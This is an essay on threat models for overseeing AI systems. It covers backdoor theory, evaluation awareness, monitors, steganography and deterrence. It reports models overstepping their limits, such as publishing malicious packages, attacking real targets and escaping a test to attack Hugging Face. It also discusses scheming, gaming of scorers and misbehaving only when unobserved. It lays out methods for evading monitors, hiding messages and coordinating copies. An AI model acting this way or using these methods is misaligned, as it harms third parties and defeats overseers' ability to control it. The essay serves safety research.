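An assistant that only occasionally sees proof that it is in real use can wait for that proof before misbehaving. Kovařík and colleagues show that extra tests can be useless in this case too. The adversary doesn't have to reason about its situation to behave differently when tested. In one experiment they cite, researchers wanted to keep digital organisms from replicating too fast, and checked their replication rate in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly in all the other episodes.

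Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves a limit that applies to every test of a certain kind. An evaluator observes a system, issues a certificate that it cannot withdraw, and stops looking. The adversary behaves exactly like a sound system until it sees the certificate. Because the evaluator's observations are the same in both cases, it certifies the adversary as often as it certifies a sound system. Let 1 − γ be the probability that it certifies a sound system, p the failure rate of a sound system, and v the failure rate when the adversary is active. Over H later uses, the expected number of extra failures is

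H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

Suppose sound systems pass the test 95% of the time and fail in 1% of uses. If the adversary fails in half of its uses once it has the certificate, it causes 4,655 extra failures in 10,000 uses. A better test cannot reduce this number unless it also rejects more sound systems.

Continued monitoring can limit how many failures an adversary causes. Singh describes a monitor that updates its evidence after every use and permanently stops the system when the evidence is strong enough. It checks for many failure rates at once, because an adversary can evade a monitor that checks for only one by keeping to a somewhat lower rate. If sound systems fail 1% of the time and the monitor has at most a 1% chance of stopping one by mistake, the adversary can cause at most about 440 extra failures in 10,000 uses, even if it can see the monitor's calculations.

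The limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of uses. Over a million uses it is about 4,650, whereas the adversary could cause 465,500 extra failures after a one-off certificate. But the monitor must receive truthful reports of failures, and it acts only after they happen. A total of 440 failures is far too many if a single one could be catastrophic.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

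Backdoors are an extreme case of choosing where to fail. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on particular inputs, called triggers, which may be so rare that no feasible number of random tests would include one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an overseer who examines the model itself can also fail to find the backdoor.

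Their adversary is a company that trains a classifier for a client, such as a bank that wants to screen loan applications. The company keeps a secret key. With the key, it can make a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that gets the application approved. Goldwasser and her colleagues considered clients with two kinds of access:

- If the client has only black-box access, the company can add a backdoor to any classifier in such a way that no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and the backdoored version differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
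- If the client has white-box access and the training data, the company can still plant a backdoor in two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices or graphs are hard. The company can do this even if it has to use the client's data and training method, as long as it controls the random numbers that go into training.

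Both results assume that the client has limited computing time. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) removes this assumption for a class of deep networks. Even an algorithm with unlimited computing power and full access to the weights can do little better than guess whether the trainer planted a backdoor. The first layer of these networks must be fixed, random and compress the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much.

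The key lets its holder take any input and find a distant one that the network treats as almost identical. Honestly trained networks of this type contain such pairs too, but nobody can feasibly find them without a key. An inspector finds nothing suspicious in the weights because the difference lies in what the trainer knows. Bogdanov and colleagues also note that in one of the 2022 white-box constructions, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides.

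### A game about a single input

An overseer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise a trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this easier problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game involves two functions that answer yes or no, both of which must come from an agreed class.

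1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a source of inputs and an original function f.
2. A referee draws a trigger at random from that source.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function f*. This must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a new random input, or f* with the trigger.
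5. The defender examines the function and the input, draws more random inputs if it likes, and says whether the input is a trigger.

A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy for the defender wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could not tell which function was the original. The attacker must also choose f before it sees the trigger. Suppose that every function in the class returns yes on exactly one input. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose an f that returns yes only on the trigger and an f* that returns yes only on some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would get a function that returns yes on one input, together with an unrelated input.

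As with Rejectron, the outcome for a defender with unlimited computing power depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For example, rules that label a number "yes" if it is above a certain threshold have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them can label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no". Christiano and colleagues proved that the best defender loses with a probability roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, up to 50%, its chance of losing if it guessed.

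The defender tries to work out what f would have answered on the suspicious input. It takes a random sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs and uses the given function's answers on them to predict that answer. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f* differ, so the prediction reflects f even if the defender received f*. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the given function's answer on the suspicious input.

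If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs and the defender wins about 98.5% of the time. A rarer backdoor helps the defender in this game, although it makes random testing less useful. But for a class with a VC dimension in the billions, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

This strategy takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also asked what a defender can do in polynomial time. They proved that any class that is efficiently learnable is also efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples of any function in the class to find a rule that almost always agrees with it. The converse is false, as they showed with a rather contrived class of random functions. They also considered some more natural classes:

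| Class | Efficiently learnable? | Efficiently defendable? |
|---|---|---|
| Small decision trees, with uniformly random inputs | Unknown | Yes |
| Small circuits of logarithmic depth | No, if a certain problem in number theory is hard | Unknown |
| Small circuits of any depth | No, under standard assumptions | No, under standard assumptions |

Here "small" means that the size is at most polynomial in the length of the input.

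A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A random input has a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching a particular leaf 30 questions deep. An attacker who can change the answer on very few inputs therefore has to use deep leaves, and the defender can flag any input that reaches one. This takes no longer than using the tree once.

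For circuits, the attacker can build in the trigger and then obfuscate the result. Obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently distinguish scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. No polynomial-time defender can then do noticeably better than guessing, even if the backdoor affects only a single input.

Complexity theorists have shown that a transformer's forward pass can compute only what shallow circuits can, so the unsolved case of shallow circuits is relevant to language models. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, calls it a central challenge to find a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

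### Correcting answers without finding the trigger

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed how to remove the effect of some backdoors without detecting them. Suppose the correct rule f is linear, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r, and the model gives wrong answers on 1% of inputs, including an input x that the attacker has chosen. The defender picks r at random, queries the model on x + r and r instead of x, and subtracts the second answer from the first. In the simplest setting, where the inputs are whole numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, x + r and r are each random inputs when taken alone. Both answers are therefore right at least 98% of the time, and a majority vote over several values of r makes an error very unlikely.

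The attacker in this setting chooses the trigger but not the task, whereas in Christiano and colleagues' game the attacker chooses the task and the trigger is random. A misaligned AI system is closer to the first attacker, since it can choose when to misbehave but usually not what people ask it to do. However, the method works only if the correct answers nearly follow a simple rule, such as a linear function or a low-degree polynomial, which is not the case for most work people give language models.

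Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compared detection and mitigation as defences, assuming that the trainer is honest and that an attacker chooses difficult inputs after training. Detection requires the defender to flag inputs on which the model is wrong, while mitigation also allows the defender to work out a new answer.

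Gluch and Goldwasser proved that, for classification, defence by mitigation is possible exactly when defence by detection is. A defender who can work out the right answer can compare it with the model's and flag any disagreement. As with transferable attacks, this reasoning fails for generative tasks. Assuming that several advanced cryptographic tools exist, they constructed a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. If the model was trained on K examples, mitigation needs only about √K new ones, or roughly a thousand for a model trained on a million. Detection fails even if the defender uses far more examples than the trainer did.

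The task is artificial, but it suggests that an overseer who can't reliably flag bad answers from a language model could sometimes have a trusted system answer the question again.

### Backdoors that arise in training

Most of these theorems are about a person who plants a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker with less control, who can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training examples. For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn the trigger rule from those labels. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it through labels. An attacker who wants a cryptographically protected backdoor therefore has to install it another way, such as by changing the model's weights directly. Kaneko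 assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, so the result doesn't help anyone find the first one.

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when it detects signs of training and stops when those signs are missing. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and the trigger is an input on which f* stops cooperating.

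They point out that this analogy is flawed because the trigger in their game is random, while in a deceptive model it would depend on the model's design and training. A defence that learns to predict what a normal model would answer may then fail, because a similar learning process produced the deception. They are more hopeful about defences like the one for decision trees, which looks at how the function reached its answer. For a language model, such a defence might detect the mechanism by which the model concludes that it is no longer in training. There are few examples of such defences so far.

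Overseers of a real model would also have some advantages over the defender in the game. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation used in the proof about circuits, although trained networks are hard to understand even without it. Developers also have the training data and can record all of training, whereas the defender in that proof lacks the secret key that the attacker used to build the backdoor, and could easily find the trigger with it.

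## What the AI system knows about its overseers and its copies

A trainer who plants an undetectable backdoor can use it because they hold a key, and an inspector without the key may fail to find the backdoor even with unlimited computing power. Knowledge can matter more than computation, so a threat model should specify it separately. For an AI system, that means specifying at least whether the system can tell a test from real use, what it knows about the checks on its behaviour, what it remembers from earlier episodes, and what it shares with other copies of the same model.

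### Telling a test from real use

A model's situational awareness is its knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. Evaluation awareness is the part that lets it recognise a test. One could measure evaluation awareness with a security game in which a referee tosses a coin to decide whether to show the model a test or a real task, then asks which it was. The measure would be the model's advantage, which is how much better than chance it guesses.

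Researchers usually report a related number, the AUROC, which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use to 12 models. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether someone would use the output or score it. They chose the questions separately for each model, because a question that works well on one model can be almost useless on another. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. A 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83, or 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, but *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that even the best model in that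 benchmark did worse than a simple human baseline.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which they did not test, and a scheming model would have a reason to pretend not to recognise the test.

An average can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a model recognises one real task in a hundred with certainty, perhaps because it includes private records too detailed for anyone to have invented, and can't distinguish the rest from tests. Its AUROC is 0.505 and its advantage in the coin-toss game is 0.005. But if it misbehaves only on the tasks it recognises, it can behave perfectly in every test and still misbehave in about 100 of 10,000 real tasks. A threat model should therefore state how often the system sees proof that a task is real, as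 well as how well it does on average.

Models also mention, without being asked, that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

A model may recognise a test without saying so in its output, so researchers also examine its activations. One method is to fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that separates two kinds of input. In all six models examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Models may not act on this information. In the open models studied in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the ability to detect a test and the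 tendency to behave differently in one could diverge substantially.

Anthropic's measure comes closer to what a threat model needs, because it counts only cases where awareness of a test appears to shape a concrete choice. Such cases occurred in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

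A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave better than usual. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites an experiment in which removing such suspicions from a model's reasoning could increase its covert actions. But a model may behave worse if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because nothing seems to be at stake.

Both effects complicate an investigation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real person's software project. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of this kind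 in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside its task in 60% of runs. It suspected an alignment test in only 2% of runs while working, but in 45% when asked about the purpose afterwards. Newer Anthropic models made such attempts in at most 1% of runs, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become better aligned or better at spotting tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made an attempt in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might have behaved differently on the real internet.

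### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

In other cases, models have treated the real world as a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model's task was to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open.

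In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a package containing malicious code on PyPI, the main site where Python programmers share and download software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. Throughout the incident, the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic tested whether the model could have recognised that it was acting on real systems. It showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each output from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the rest. The model therefore had the ability to recognise its situation but did not use it, so a benchmark that measures only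 the ability would have been misleading.

The researchers also replayed the incident with altered evidence. When they added stronger signs of a real system just before the model committed to the upload, it said the target might be real about 88% of the time, up from 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Telling the model outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% when given three turns earlier.

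Anthropic first suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks that explanation relied too heavily on what the models wrote. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions and in 27% when the question was presented as a private note that its operators would not read. Anthropic calls the effect modest and found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

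The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a replica. The model stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

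One possible cause is that many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so "this is simulated" is usually the right guess in training.

This sort of error doesn't fit easily into a cryptographic threat model. Cryptographers can specify just the most an adversary might know, because an adversary that plays optimally never does worse for knowing more. But Mythos 5 may have done more harm because it misjudged its situation. Anthropic thinks proper isolation from the internet would have prevented these incidents, and isolation works regardless of what the model believes. A safety claim that instead relies on a model being careful when the stakes are real needs evidence that the model will notice when they are.

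The model's mistake also affected a monitor. When Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors on the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. In OpenAI's tests of Astra as a monitor, however, reading another agent's reasoning had made detection much more reliable. An overseer could run one monitor with the reasoning and one without it, and investigate when their results differ.

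### Which secrets survive publication

Anthropic has published the full Mythos 5 transcript, and developers regularly publish descriptions of their monitors and tests. Future models may well be trained on these. By Kerckhoffs's principle, a threat model should assume that the system knows the general plan for overseeing it, including the kinds of monitor in use and the fact that some apparent opportunities are traps.

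Beyond the general plan, one can grade what an AI system knows about another that supervises it on a three-step scale:

- *Black-box*: it knows what techniques overseers might use, but can't try anything out on this supervisor.
- *Gray-box*: it can also submit queries to the supervisor and see the results.
- *White-box*: it has the supervisor's weights and source code.

(For an overseer examining a model, "black-box access" normally includes queries.)

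Black-box access to a supervisor may help the system more than it seems to, because supervisors trained in similar ways can share weaknesses. In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained a program that beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo in 97% of games, and the same attack sometimes worked on two other strong Go programs.

Ordinary safeguards can move a system up the scale. In one mode of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, a classifier checks each proposed action, and the agent sees when an action is blocked and why. This helps an honest agent find an acceptable way to do its task, but it also lets a dishonest one query the classifier. Anthropic applied the classifier to the incident transcripts and found that it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions. In a few replays, the model often tried to get around the blocks, but with fairly simple variations that the classifier usually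 blocked too. After three denials in a row, the tool asks the user what to do, which limits how much an agent can learn.

If the supervisor is a copy of the system, the system may not need to query it. The system could judge an action itself and predict that the supervisor would judge it similarly. Evaluators could measure this kind of knowledge by having the system predict the supervisor's decisions on new actions and comparing its accuracy with that of a model given only the published description.

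A few secrets remain useful even if the system knows everything else. The best is the random choice of which past actions to audit, which still works if the system knows the audit rate, the auditors' methods and the code that draws the sample. But the random numbers have to be unpredictable. If the generator is seeded with the current date, an agent with access to company servers could predict which actions will be audited.

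Fresh test cases are also useful, but each one loses value once a transcript containing it gets into training data. A new test has to look like real use, and many don't. In Li and colleagues' study, three leading models rated transcripts from some of the benchmarks as more than 83% likely, on average, to come from tests.

Developers can make tests more realistic by taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the model being tested write a new one. The earlier messages may still contain clues that it is a test. Li and colleagues found that how much a real transcript seemed like a test depended on which model had originally produced it, and that regenerating up to nine of the final messages did not remove the effect. They recommend using transcripts from the same model family as the model being tested.

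### Memory between episodes

A system's memory limits what it can learn from its queries. Suppose each of a million episodes allows three blocked actions. A system that starts every episode afresh can draw on at most three of them at any time, while one that can leave notes for later episodes might draw on three million. A system without memory also can't tell whether it has met a trap before, so overseers can reuse it.

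An overseer can measure memory by planting a fact in one episode and testing whether it affects behaviour in later ones. Information may pass through saved notes, shared code or any other file that the system can open in a later episode. Training can also carry information, though more slowly, because a model trained on past episodes can learn from them without any notes.

A model can lose information even within a single long task, because a program replaces the earlier text with a summary when the text grows too long. This step is called compaction. In the Mythos 5 incident, the share of answers acknowledging real-world effects was near zero before the second compaction and rose to about 40% just after it. The change in what the model remembered may have altered its account of the situation, although nothing outside had changed. A threat model for an agent that works for days should specify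 who writes these summaries and whether the agent can use them to pass instructions to itself.

### Copies that share an aim

A company that worries about spies can ask a second employee to review each important change. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* explains why this works less well for AI. Spies are very unlikely to make up even 10% of a company's employees. If 5% are spies and two randomly chosen colleagues review a change, the chance that both are spies is about 0.25%. But copies of one model have the same weights, so if one is scheming, the others may well be too. In that case, adding more copies as reviewers gives little extra protection.

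Evaluators can test whether a model reports its own misbehaviour less often than other models' misbehaviour by giving it a mix of similar examples from both to review. A scheming model might report everything if it recognised the test, so the reviews would have to look like real ones.

Copies with the same aim may still have trouble coordinating. Suppose 1,000 copies are working separately and want exactly one of them to attack, because a second attack would attract attention. If they can communicate, they can agree on which one attacks. Otherwise, the simplest plan is for each to attack with probability 1/1000, which gives about a 37% chance that none attacks, a 37% chance that exactly one does and a 26% chance that two or more do.

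The plan also requires each copy to deliberately act at a very low rate, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test of this ability. Copies might do better by relying on a Schelling point, a cue that all of them would think of, such as a rare feature of a task. Redwood Research suggests that scheming models could use such cues to coordinate even when overseers run sting operations, in which the overseer sends a message that seems to come from another copy.

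### Hidden messages in text

Separating the copies doesn't stop them from coordinating if they can pass messages through their ordinary work. Hiding a message in innocent-looking text is called steganography, and in theory it can be undetectable. Suppose a writer is equally likely to use "big" or "large" at each of many points in a report. The writer encrypts a message with a one-time pad, writes "large" for every 1 and "big" for every 0, and sends the report to someone with the key. The encrypted bits are as random as coin tosses, so the word choices have the same probabilities as in a report with no message. An overseer without the key therefore can't tell whether the report contains a message, even with unlimited computing power.

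The cryptographer Christian Cachin measured the security of such schemes by relative entropy. If an ordinary text x has probability P(x), and the same text has probability Q(x) when texts carry messages, then

D = Σ P(x) · log₂ (P(x)/Q(x))

When D is zero, the overseer can only guess. If D is 0.01 bits per text, an overseer judging whether a single text carries a message has an advantage over guessing of at most about 0.03. But D adds up over independent texts, so after 1,000 of them it is 10 bits, and the formula no longer rules out near-certain detection. The more the copies use an imperfect scheme, the greater their risk of being detected.

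A perfectly hidden message also can't contain more bits than the entropy of the text, which measures how much free choice the writer had. A yes-or-no answer can hide at most one bit, while a long essay can hide many. Overseers can reduce this capacity by requiring short answers in a fixed format, or by having a trusted model paraphrase the text. Paraphrasing would scramble a code based on choosing between "big" and "large", but it might preserve one based on the choice of examples or the order of the points. AISI lists finding theoretical limits on paraphrasing and monitoring as an open problem.

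Steganography, or hiding messages in ordinary text, would be harder for a language model than for a person with a codebook. Strong schemes probably need more sequential computation than the model can do between tokens. The model's copies also need a key that the overseer can't obtain, even though the overseer has their weights and can read what they write. Finally, a separate program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so to send a chosen bit reliably, the model has to give one word a probability near 1 where it would normally spread the probability over several. An overseer who records the probabilities might notice this, although a model can also give a word a high probability for innocent reasons.

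Cruder codes may be enough to get past a careless overseer, and AISI cites experiments from 2025 in which models developed ciphers spontaneously. One way to detect such codes might be to have a model translate its own hidden reasoning into plain language. But a model might also produce sinister translations of innocent text, and AISI asks whether there is a reliable way to filter out these false alarms.

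### What the overseer knows

Overseers know far more about an AI system than a company knows about its employees. Spies in a company can meet outside work, research its defences in private and take instructions from a government, whereas an AI developer can control most of what a model reads, keep its instances apart and erase its memory. Redwood Research argues that this makes sting operations easier to run on models than on spies, because the overseer can try many versions on a model that doesn't remember earlier ones.

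Shared weights also help the overseer. Catching one spy may reveal little about the others, but once developers catch a scheming model, they can study that same model in as many further experiments as they like. They may need to, because a model may have hidden abilities, while a spy's abilities are roughly human. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation the possibility that they are stronger than the company believes.

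Complete records help only if someone searches them well. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. A wider search covered about 481 million. A program picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a model reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Researchers who have a model's weights can also look for knowledge that the model doesn't express. One of Anthropic's tools translates activations into short passages of English. For 44 of the model's 234 actions that explicitly referred to a simulation, the tool's output suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence because the tool sometimes makes things up.

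Developers can also rerun part of training. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with a wider range of exercises on respecting limits, such as stopping when a task is impossible. The new version had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, compared with 4 for the released model.

AISI tested whether Mythos 5 would still attack if it were given different information just beforehand. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary that the model would have seen just before it submitted malicious code, added evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools. With 16 such changes, the model still attacked in every run they observed, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm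 a real person. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Replays like these are informative only if the model responds as it would in the original situation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its responses.

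## Attackers who cheat only when they expect to escape detection

Two AI systems with the same computing power, queries and knowledge may still behave differently if only one of them is willing to risk detection. Cryptographers account for this when they design protocols for parties who don't trust each other. Suppose two companies want to count the customers they share without showing each other their lists. A *semi-honest* company follows the protocol but examines every message it receives for clues about the other list. A *malicious* company may break the rules in any way, for instance by sending false messages. Protocols that withstand only semi-honest parties are efficient but give weak protection. Those that withstand malicious parties protect much better, but in the 2000s very few were fast enough to use.

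*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) defined an adversary between these extremes. A *covert* adversary will cheat in any way it can, but only if the chance of detection is low enough. Aumann and Lindell had in mind companies, politicians and diplomats who would happily cheat but fear the embarrassment of being caught.

### The deterrence factor

Aumann and Lindell's definition of security against covert adversaries covers every efficient adversary, cautious or not. It guarantees that if a strategy leads to successful cheating with probability p, the honest parties detect cheating with probability at least ε · p, where ε is called the *deterrence factor*. Aumann and Lindell had also considered defining a covert adversary as one whose messages nobody can efficiently distinguish from honest ones, but that definition would give no protection against an adversary that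 accepts a one-in-a-million risk of exposure.

The guarantee has to depend on p because an adversary may cheat only occasionally. If it cheats in 1% of runs, the honest parties have nothing to detect in the other 99%, so no protocol could catch it in half of all runs. With ε = 1/2, the honest parties must catch it in at least 0.5% of all runs.

Aumann and Lindell achieved this by spot checks. In the semi-honest protocol they started from, one company prepares a scrambled program that compares the two lists, and the other company runs it. The second company can't see what the program does, so the first could send one that reveals names instead of a count. In the covert version, the first company prepares s copies and scrambles each one separately. The second company picks all but one at random and has them opened. If they are all correct, it runs the copy that is left. A single false copy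 escapes only if it happens to be the unopened one, so

Pr[detection] = 1 − 1/s

Two copies give a deterrence factor of 1/2, and ten give 9/10. Preparing more than one false copy doesn't help the cheater, because the second company is then certain to open at least one. The full protocol must also stop a cheater from tampering with the data that represent the other side's inputs, which lowers the factor slightly.

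Covert security takes less work to achieve because it allows a fair chance that cheating succeeds. A protocol for malicious adversaries has to make success extremely unlikely, and if it relied on opening all but one copy, it would need a million copies to reduce the chance to one in a million. Better methods existed, but the work required by one of the most efficient grew in proportion to a security parameter that had to be at least 680. Aumann and Lindell's protocol for the weakest version of their definition needed only about twice the work of the semi-honest protocol to reach ε = 1/2.

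### When cheating pays

The proof guarantees a risk of detection, but it doesn't establish that the risk will deter anyone. That depends on what the adversary stands to win and lose. Suppose a system gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if its overseers catch it. On average, cheating pays when

(1 − ε)G > εL

or, equivalently, when ε is less than G/(G + L). If L is 4G, a deterrence factor of 0.2 is just enough to remove the incentive. If ε is 0.9, even a loss of G/9 is enough.

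This calculation assumes that an attacker gains nothing if the overseers catch it cheating. In the journal version of their paper, Aumann and Lindell (2010) distinguish guarantees under which a detected attacker learns nothing from weaker ones under which it may keep what it learned. They compare the weaker kind to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. If the attacker keeps its gain, cheating is worthwhile whenever G > εL. With L = 4G, the deterrence factor then has to be 0.25 instead of 0.2, and if L is smaller than G, even certain detection won't deter the attacker.

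The same distinction applies to AI oversight. A monitor that blocks an action before it takes effect prevents the system from gaining anything by it, but if an audit detects the action later, the system may keep what it gained, such as a copy of its weights on an outside server.

### What an AI system has to lose

G and L are roughly amounts of money for a company, but for an AI system they depend on aims that the overseers may not know. Retraining is a serious loss to a system that is trying to preserve its goals. If a system pursues only its score in the current episode, later retraining is no loss to it, and L is at most the score it forfeits. Shutting down one copy may be only a small loss to a system if other copies pursue the same aim.

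L also depends on what the system expects to happen if it behaves well. If its developers plan to replace it next month, shutting it down now takes away only a month. Overseers can't easily estimate L from good behaviour because, until the incentives change, a system deterred by the risk of detection behaves the same as one that has no wish to cheat.

The incentives could change suddenly if the system finds an opportunity to put itself permanently beyond correction. G then includes everything it could do afterwards. If G is 99 times L, the deterrence factor has to reach 0.99. Deterrence against minor cheating may even encourage a patient system, such as Carlsmith's schemer, to wait for such a chance, because each small offence risks exposure, and exposure would remove the later opportunity. Overseers who saw the system decline thousands of small temptations would therefore learn little about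 what it would do with a decisive one.

Current language models don't weigh penalties consistently. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required the company to use suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt only stated the requirement, ten of the models chose a certified supplier every time. Okamoto and colleagues then added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for its Gemma 4 31B, while five other models still complied every time.

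The fine equalled the saving, so breaking the rule saved money on average whenever the probability of detection was below 1. The models that switched to breaking the rule therefore made the profitable choice, but they had obeyed when they knew of no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often once they were fined for it. Telling a system how likely it is to be caught can therefore backfire if the probability is too low.

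A penalty may also fail to deter an agent that doesn't regard it as a loss. In a simulated society described in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and carried on offending. Its instructions were to create conflict, and it treated each report against it as more conflict.

### Detection and reachability in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had found an improvised message board, and 684 of them joined the attack. In *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, Graber (2026) modelled their decisions as a mean field game, in which many players each have little influence alone and respond to the crowd as a whole.

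Each task in the test required the agent to find a hidden answer. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But they had read in the test's published description that a judge would also check how they got their answers. They believed reading the board had left a permanent mark on their transcripts and might disqualify them. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it.

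In Graber's model, an attack is worthwhile when

π · R > (1 − π) · η

Here π is the probability the agent assigns to the scorer checking how it got the answer. The *reachability* R of the record is how quickly an attack would let the agents alter the evidence. The *detection hazard* η is the rate at which an attacker expects its overseers to find and terminate it.

The factor 1 − π appears because a terminated agent loses only the score it would otherwise have received. An agent that is sure the check will disqualify it has no score to lose, so L is zero. The agents recruiting others on the board made the same argument when they told those who had already read the answers that joining meant "NO scoring value loss".

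So no agent attacks unless π exceeds η/(η + R). If R is 1 and η is 0.5, agents attack once they think a check is more than one-third likely. Raising η to 4 raises the threshold to 80%. If agents can't alter the record at all, R is zero, and an agent that sees some risk of detection and isn't certain of a check won't attack.

Graber therefore recommends records that agents can't alter, since this works without knowing what the agents want. Announcing that nobody will check how agents got their answers would also prevent the attack, but then the test couldn't detect cheating. Decoy credentials that raise an alarm when an agent uses them would increase η, but the η needed depends on the agents' beliefs and abilities. In this model, a more credible check makes an attack more likely if the agents can reach the evidence.

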